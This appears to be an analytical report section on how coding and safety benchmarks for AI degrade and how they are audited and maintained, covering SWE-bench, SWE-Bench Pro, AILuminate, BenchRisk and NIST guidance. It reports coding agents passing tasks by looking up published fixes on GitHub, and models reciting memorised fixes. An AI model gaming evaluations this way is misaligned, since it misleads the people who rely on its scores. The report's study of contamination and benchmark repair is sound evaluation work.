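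OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly by having GPT-5 question models from three companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. Given a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the new condition in the fix. Claude quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it that the fix had removed. Gemini, given only a task's number, reproduced details of the task's description and the exact change.

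These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much that exposure raised the models' scores. OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated tasks for each model, or a comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen. The recited code also appears in public copies of the projects, so the models may have learned it there rather than from the benchmark's own files.

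Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public data invalidates such benchmarks. He argues that initial scores near 0% show that models do not memorise the answers (Press, 2026). This is a good argument against large-scale memorisation in the early models, since most of the fixes were already public. It is less convincing for later models, which may memorise more and which OpenAI found reproducing fixes.

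When researchers know a model's training data, they can measure the effect more directly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan's study of two older coding benchmarks. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Some of that gap may arise because common problems are also easier.

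### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, many of which would take a professional hours or days. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held out for later use, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, and people checked the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the public tasks because, when it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

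The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but this exaggerates the models' progress. The original runs were limited to $2 and 50 turns per task, according to a note in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scores also depend on the agent software. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

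Some agents also looked up the published fixes. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the public set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because models were copying solutions.

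OpenAI published its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026, a date confirmed by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher then judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken (34.1%). One task's description specifies a single space, but its hidden test requires two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, retracted its recommendation and named no replacement.

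A benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken can have a ceiling above 70%, because weak tests in some of the broken tasks let incomplete solutions pass. The first review put these at 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. That leaves about 170 tasks that a model should fail if it relies only on the description, and a ceiling of about 77%. The best score was higher, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 26 of those 170 tasks by guessing, remembering the fix or looking it up.

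The benchmark's makers do not seem to have published a separate reply. The closest thing to one is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Scale AI released with Reflection AI in October 2026. Jeff Da worked on both versions. The team reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, two thirds of the total. Just over half of these 480 tasks had problems with the grading software or the environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests, the faults closest to OpenAI's categories, affected 190 of the 731 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents.

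Dan and colleagues tested each revised description by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix. They kept the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of V2's 642 tasks, so the repaired benchmark was already saturated for the strongest models at release. It still separates weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which solved 87.2%. Scores range more widely on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two points, so small gaps mean little.

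### An auditor with a stake in the ranking

OpenAI was auditing tests that rank its own models. The Decoder noted in February that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, especially those with open models. By July, OpenAI had a more obvious interest. In Artificial Analysis's index, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Scale AI is not neutral either. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped using Scale as a supplier around the time Scale made a deal with Meta, an OpenAI competitor.

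The main findings hold up despite these interests. OpenAI's first audit found contamination in its own GPT-5.2, and Scale AI's repairs roughly confirm the error rate found by the second. OpenAI also didn't rank first on the repaired version, where its GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, below two of Anthropic's models.

A better criticism is that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, as Ganhotra points out, although it had released all the developers' ratings in 2024. The effect is visible in *One to More, More to One* (2026), which removed 113 doubtful tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's published evidence supported only one of the removals, and the other 112 came from an independent public audit.

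Task-level verdicts would also help people reinterpret old scores. Suppose a model solved 404 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Its score on the 418 tasks without faults would be 97% if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, but 89% if it passed 31 of them. Outsiders can't calculate that score without a list of the faulty tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

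### Precautions and how well they work

Organisers hide a unique string, called a canary string, among test items to check for contamination. Developers can also use it to find those items in their training data and delete them. This works only if developers search for the string and people who copy the tasks leave it in. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen a copy without it. Encrypting the files or protecting them with a password stops web crawlers from reading them until someone posts an open copy. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings but gives no evidence of how well either works. Neither would have been enough for SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in the projects' own public code.

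SWE-Bench Pro takes its public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to deter companies from training on the code. OpenAI's tests in February were encouraging, but two months later OpenAI noted in its GPT-5.5 announcement, quoted by Ganhotra, that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on these tasks. Anthropic reported similar signs for some of the problems when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

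Recent tasks offer stronger protection, since a model can't have memorised a fix written after its training data ended. But organisers have to keep collecting new tasks, because each new model has more recent training data. New tasks can also have the same faults as earlier ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a project that collects tasks automatically, tried seven models on 300 of its tasks and again found tests that expect names missing from the description.

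Private splits keep the code itself secret. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the startups' code and 23.1% on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% and 22.7%. GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors and Claude's is less than two, so only GPT-5's is clearly more than chance. Even that drop may just mean that the private code is harder. Outsiders also can't check the private tasks for faults, although Scale AI built them in much the same way as the public ones. OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks, but its audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the public tasks.

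Blocking internet access during the test and removing later project history have the clearest measured effect, the 114 lost passes. These measures prevent a model from looking up a fix, though it can still use one it remembers.

### When to retire a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure and seven criteria for retiring benchmarks. It sets no numerical thresholds and treats the criteria as guidance that should develop through precedent. The table applies the criteria to the two coding benchmarks.

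| Criterion | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 80.9%, with a ceiling near 84% | 99.4% on V2 |
| Contamination | Three companies' models recited fixes | Milder signs |
| Statistical bias (unbalanced items) | 196 tasks under 15 minutes, 45 over an hour | No clear sign |
| Many annotation errors | At least 16% of tasks | About 30% before repair |
| Obsolete task | No | No |
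| Invalid assumptions | Passing the tests means a correct fix | The same |
| Semantic drift (changed meanings) | No clear sign | No clear sign |

Tests can also go out of date in simpler ways. According to an update in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the maintainers removed some tests in February 2026 because they worked only if the year was 2025.

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish partial deprecation, which repairs or removes the bad items, from full deprecation. Wrong labels and leaked items often need only partial deprecation, while an obsolete task or a false assumption usually requires full deprecation. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a partial deprecation. For SWE-bench Verified, removing the 82 faulty tasks would address the known errors but not the contamination, because the fixes for the remaining tasks would still be in public code. OpenAI was therefore right to stop using the benchmark to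 compare leading models.

Under the framework, a benchmark's developers would normally make the decision, since they know it best. If they have disappeared or refuse to act, a government agency, an industry consortium or a public-interest group may make it instead. Developers could appeal, and the process should have a contact person, a deadline and a review board of independent experts. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was a natural choice to announce the benchmark's faults. It had not helped create SWE-Bench Pro, so it could only withdraw its own recommendation.

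Whoever decides to withdraw a benchmark should publish a report that names the affected version and gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old scores. The developers should plan from the start to archive the data and the code that generated them, and researchers and legal investigators should still have access. OpenAI gave its reasons both times and an alternative the first time, but it never gave a timetable or a way to correct old scores.

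Recommending a replacement benchmark is risky if nobody has audited it as carefully as the original. To illustrate their framework, San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional report that retires the original SWE-bench in November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after that date.

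## AILuminate: private questions maintained by a consortium

MLCommons maintains AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. This permanent nonprofit organisation grew out of MLPerf, a project for measuring how fast computers run machine learning. It keeps AILuminate's scored questions private, holds others in reserve and plans to replace questions as they become less useful for testing. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, kept the same 500 public tasks until OpenAI abandoned it.

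### What AILuminate tests

In *AILuminate* (2025), Ghosh, Luger and colleagues describe version 1.0 of the benchmark, which measures how well a chatbot resists prompts that ask for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted content, such as "How do I make a bomb?" The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, defamation, breaches of privacy, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. MLCommons puts the total at 24,000 prompts. The benchmark has both practice and hidden prompts, and MLCommons runs it privately.

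Several language models, fine-tuned for this job, judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's written rules, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Each chatbot then gets a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. Buyers without technical training can use these grades, which also give developers less to tune against than exact percentages would, much as the Ladder withholds small changes in score. However, grades can hide a real difference between two systems or make a tiny one near a boundary look like a full step.

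Version 1.0 tests only single prompts and the responses to them, in American English. A chatbot that refuses a blunt request but gives in after twenty messages could therefore get a good grade. Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

### Who decides

MLCommons has existed since 2020. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, and not a charity. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies.

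A working group that anyone could join developed AILuminate. Most members were researchers and engineers, and volunteers led the eight workstreams. The group settled design questions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Another nonprofit, the AI Verify Foundation, helped develop the benchmark and is leading work on a Chinese version.

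Companies take part through their employees. The AILuminate paper's first author works for Nvidia, and its co-authors include staff of Google, Meta, Intel, Qualcomm and Cohere. One of the three chairs works for Google, and the other two are at Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Several of these companies make chatbots of the kind AILuminate grades.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a lasting benchmark needs corporate as well as academic support, because universities alone cannot sustain one. That is plausible, since the academics behind RobustBench have changed it little since early 2025. But a group that works by consensus may struggle to adopt a rule that its members' products would fail. Employees of chatbot developers help write the rules at MLCommons, whereas ARC Prize gives its donors no say over methods.

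### When a prompt stops being useful

A prompt that every current chatbot handles safely no longer helps to show which chatbot is safer. MLCommons plans to detect such prompts with item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations use for the SAT, the American university entrance test, and for medical licensing exams. In a common form of the theory,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

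where P is the chance that a chatbot responds safely to a prompt, θ is how safe the chatbot is in general, and b is how difficult the prompt is. The chance is one half when θ equals b. The number a, called discrimination, determines how steeply P rises around that point. One response to the prompt provides

a²P(1 − P)

units of information about θ.

If a prompt has a = 1 and its difficulty equals the chatbot's θ, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. If the prompt is four units too easy, P is about 0.98 and the information is 0.018, about one fourteenth as much. The standard error of the estimate of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched prompts therefore give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred that are four units too easy give 0.75. An organiser would need about 1,400 of the easy prompts to reach 0.2.

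Prompts that separate current systems most sharply can also become uninformative fastest as systems improve. With a = 2, a well-matched prompt provides 1 unit of information, four times as much as with a = 1. When the prompt is four units too easy, it provides only 0.0013 units, about 1/750 as much as when it is well matched.

The method has weaknesses when the test takers are chatbots. Estimating a and b reliably takes many test takers. Exam boards have thousands, but there are far fewer leading chatbots, and many of those are closely related. The formula also assumes a single underlying trait, but a chatbot may be careful about weapons but not about legal advice.

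In a safety test, a prompt that all leading systems handle safely does little to rank them, but a new system's failure on it would be alarming. MLCommons should keep some of these prompts as a basic check, even if their information value is close to zero.

### The 2026 plan for renewing prompts

MLCommons calls its plan the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. AILuminate version 1.0 already has private testing, reserve prompts and working relationships with the companies whose systems it tests. MLCommons said it would build the first parts of the new system during 2026, and a later paper is to give the exact criteria for selecting prompts.

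| | Version 1.0 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Reserve prompts available | Measured decline triggers it |
| Writers | Contracted suppliers | Staff, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public, hired specialists |
| Human review | As needed | Routine for uncertain cases, with a measured share of prompts checked |
| Records | Not described | Writer, date, method and reason for every prompt |

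The system would replace prompts based on their performance rather than on a fixed schedule. It would look for signs such as a prompt becoming less able to distinguish between systems, scores near the maximum, or prompts producing increasingly similar results. After each change, it would recalculate how well the set covers the 12 hazards, how difficulty is spread and how varied the language is. If it found too few hard prompts about privacy, for instance, the next round of writers would be asked to write more.

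Replacing prompts can change a grade even when the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 1% of 500 easy prompts and 9% of 500 hard ones, or 5% overall. If the organiser swaps 250 of the easy prompts for hard ones, the overall rate rises to 7%. MLCommons says that rebalancing will preserve the measurement properties of the set. But if it kept the difficulty the same, the prompts would soon become too easy as chatbots improved. Exam boards handle changes in difficulty by repeating some old questions in each new test and using them to put both tests on one scale. AILuminate could do the same with some of its hidden prompts.

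The new writers would have to qualify, and MLCommons would record their status at each step. MLCommons compares this with Wikimedia, which gives contributors different levels of trust. A wider group should produce more varied prompts than a few suppliers could. However, a volunteer who works for a chatbot company would know some of the questions used to test that company's product. The plan has no rule about this, but MLCommons could easily use its records to exclude prompts written by a company's own staff when grading that company's system.

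MLCommons wants qualified people to review the prompts on which the judge models are unsure, often because the prompt is ambiguous or depends on culture. It says most organisers either accept noisy scores for these prompts or quietly drop them, even though the prompts may test the most important boundaries. It cites a 2026 finding by Messing that disagreement between judges over individual items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety scores. MLCommons also wants to report the share of prompts that qualified reviewers have checked for each hazard.

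Sending thousands of requests for harmful content would normally set off a provider's abuse alarms, so MLCommons has to agree on each test with the provider. The provider can then tell which traffic is the test. A dishonest provider could store the prompts, or apply stricter filters to that account than to ordinary customers. Occasional checks from an ordinary account would help detect the stricter filtering, though they might trigger the alarms that the agreements are meant to avoid.

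### BenchRisk: rating the benchmarks

To support its claim that AILuminate will last, MLCommons cites a score from BenchRisk, which rates benchmarks by the precautions their makers have taken. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. BenchRisk scores five qualities: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.

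Each failure has a severity s between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Each precaution reduces the severity or the likelihood by some fraction r, and the benchmark earns

s − s(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

points for the reduction. For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, a failure with severity 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points for each quality and rescale them so that 100 means precautions have removed all the known risk.

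AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, the highest of the 26 benchmarks. The private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 came second with 52, and no other benchmark reached 30. GSM8K scored 5 and the exam collection MMLU scored 11. The median was 5.5, which MLCommons gives as 5. AILuminate also had the highest average across the five qualities (74), but it scored only 51 for comprehensiveness.

As one precaution, AILuminate keeps its judge models private. A developer that had them could build them into its own chatbot, block every response they would mark as unsafe, and get a perfect grade. The drawback is that outsiders can't examine the judges for errors.

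These scores rate precautions, so a benchmark with a high longevity score may still wear out quickly. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with the rise in model scores on seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI's private tasks lasted longest, but the researchers consider the sample far too small to draw conclusions. Leading models have since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks too.

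The ratings also depend on judgement. When five of the co-authors separately rated BBQ, a test of social bias, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In future, benchmark developers can rate themselves without providing evidence, on the grounds that they know their own practices best.

### Who rated AILuminate

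Six of BenchRisk's 11 authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper, though MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent. McGregor and colleagues mark the three benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk: AILuminate, its predecessor (version 0.5) and BBQ. For three benchmarks, apparently the same ones, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores and BenchRisk's authors confirmed them.

The scores show little sign that the authors simply favoured their own work. BBQ scored 0 for longevity, and version 0.5 came 12th by average score, with 41. AILuminate leads the next benchmark on longevity by 23 points, so even a fairly large bias would leave it in first place.

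The list of failures is a more serious problem than the individual ratings. It began as a record of the faults that the MLCommons team found in version 0.5, and grew while the team was building AILuminate to fix them. A benchmark naturally scores well on a checklist drawn from its own development. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the benchmarks they examined first, but they also expect an opposite effect, because they may have missed problems specific to later ones. The score of 75 is good evidence that AILuminate's makers took many sensible precautions, but people from outside MLCommons would need to extend the list before the score could serve as an independent assessment.

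The two accounts also conflict on who wrote the prompts. MLCommons says that people wrote all 24,000, while McGregor and colleagues name AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce data. If a model helped write the prompts, it might have an unfair advantage or disadvantage when tested on them. The planned records of each prompt's origin would settle such questions in future.

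Other benchmarks are much further behind. One survey found that 45 of 56 medical benchmarks had no maintenance plan. Researchers also keep using tests that have stopped working. In *Position* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but remained popular in safety research after 2024. BenchRisk gives RealToxicityPrompts a longevity score of 0.

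### Private questions with a published design

AILuminate hides its prompts but publishes its hazard definitions and its rules for judging responses. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend this combination for benchmarks in general in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that combines the results. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

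Their argument draws partly on economic models in which an organiser sets a test and a developer then decides how to prepare. In one model, by Braverman and Garg, the best balance between accurate results and effort wasted on gaming requires some randomness in the scoring. A hidden test set that keeps changing adds this randomness, because the same AI model may score differently each time, and developers gain less from tuning it to particular questions.

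Another model, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, concerns hidden weights. For example, suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between two hazards, and its reward is the weighted sum of that effort. If it knows that the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, it will put everything into the first hazard and earn 8, since an even split would earn only 5. If the organiser instead secretly picks at random which hazard gets the weight of 0.8, concentrating on one hazard earns either 8 or 2, while an even split always earns 5. Both choices average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both hazards.

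Truong and colleagues note that the models' results depend on their assumptions, and that openness can help when developers respond with real improvements rather than tricks. In safety, the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, training a chatbot to refuse published requests for bomb instructions makes it safer if it also refuses new wordings, but otherwise only improves its test score.

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests, including the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

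| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Active questions confidential | Detailed specifications and validation studies public |
| NIST face recognition tests | Test data secret, often even afterwards | Protocols, metrics and error analyses public |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Unpublished datasets | Broad categories and general method public |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors, but a public rating formula | Rules and ranking process public |
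| HELM (Stanford) | Almost entirely public | 42 scenarios and seven metrics fully documented |

The SAT comes closest to their ideal. The College Board, which runs it, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades. An equivalent study for AILuminate would check whether chatbots with poor grades cause more harm in use. AILuminate's questions are harder to keep secret than the SAT's, because a student remembers only a few questions, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every prompt in full.

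NIST avoids that problem because vendors give it their face recognition algorithms to test. MLCommons could test downloadable chatbots the same way, but companies are unlikely to hand over their best commercial models.

SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, shows how a private test can lose trust. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so its clients may train on tasks that resemble its test questions. Scale's standing with the US government has nevertheless grown. In October 2026, under a partnership with NIST's AI centre, it released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

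Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about the scoring rule. They first count it as content, which they say should be private, and object to Chatbot Arena's public rating formula. Later they say organisers should publish scoring criteria. For a safety grade, publishing the formula seems right, because buyers can't use the grade if they don't know what separates Good from Excellent. The organiser can still hide the prompts and the judge models.

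### The case for releasing every answer

Jiang and colleagues argue for much more openness and want organisers to release item-level data, meaning each question with every model's response and score. Their repository, OpenEval, has more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses and scores.

Item-level data can often show which questions are faulty, while an average score can't. For each question, Jiang and colleagues calculate the correlation between models' scores on it and their scores on the rest of the test. Models that do well elsewhere also do well on a good question, and one MMLU question has a correlation of 0.84. On two others the correlation is near zero or negative, and the models that were better on the rest of the test did worse. Such questions may have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. MMLU-Pro, a revised version of MMLU, has far fewer of them,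 but some remained even after expert review.

The data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. In one set of 1,000 simple logic puzzles, a model might read, for example, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and then have to answer what Emily is afraid of. The puzzles should all test the same skill, but they fell into three groups, largely according to which animal was the right answer. Some models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on a preference for particular animals.

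Jiang and colleagues oppose secrecy, arguing that hiding the data widens the gap between its owners and everyone else, and that publishing it would help more researchers detect contamination. But detecting contamination does not reverse it, and nobody can make a published question secret again. Publishing AILuminate's private questions would also circulate thousands of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

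MLCommons could adopt part of their proposal and still keep its prompts hidden. If it published each system's result on each prompt, identified only by number, outsiders could find prompts that are too easy or that worse systems pass more often than better ones. They could not work out why, because they would need to see the questions and answers, as Jiang and colleagues did when they examined the logic puzzles. Releasing suitable prompts after they are retired would make some of that analysis possible.

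NIST suggests a similar compromise: evaluators share full records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest as a held-out test. To show the benefit of sharing, it cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders measure how much models had gained by reading the fix in a project's later history.

### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle advise replacing fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks, and they consider competitions the best way to do this. If every system faces new tasks at the same time, no developer can have trained on them. The organisers can publish everything after the contest, so outsiders can inspect the questions without spoiling the next one.

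Jiang and colleagues object that such results are hard to reproduce and compare, and that setting aside so much existing data wastes effort. A system that entered in March and one that entered in September will have answered different questions. A company choosing a chatbot also needs a grade when it is ready to buy, and the chatbot may have changed since the last contest. The argument for competitions is stronger in research, where the aim is to find out whether a method works on something new.

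AILuminate's planned rotation is a compromise between a fixed test and a competition. New prompts would enter continuously, but most would stay long enough for the organisers to compare systems. McGregor and colleagues recommend such precautions for benchmarks that inform real decisions, such as whether a chatbot is safe to deploy. They don't want every benchmark to be this private, because researchers make faster progress with data they can download.

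### What NIST asks of evaluators

People who rely on benchmark scores have little official guidance. The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

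*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's recommendations. Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it. They should also keep conditions comparable between models, make the test resemble real use, and control costs, since a model can score higher by reasoning for longer. The draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model may look up the answers. Reports should include standard errors or confidence intervals and claim no more than the test supports.

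This advice would have prevented several mistakes made with older benchmarks, such as treating tiny differences as real. But its three parts are for people who use benchmarks, and none covers how to maintain one. An evaluator who follows the advice carefully can still end up with a stale or faulty test that nobody is responsible for repairing.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. It does not cover how to build a benchmark either. It advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark is saturated, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It also advises them to read the test items themselves where possible, which is difficult with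 a private benchmark like AILuminate.

NIST has also begun to run hidden tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program from July 2026 in which experts contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Experts learn how leading models perform on their data, and developers learn how their models compare with others. NIST has committed to keeping the data out of training.

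The comment period for AI 800-2 ended on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. In July, the international guide still referred to the initial draft. On 24 November, the same NIST centre, by then called CAISSI, released a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.
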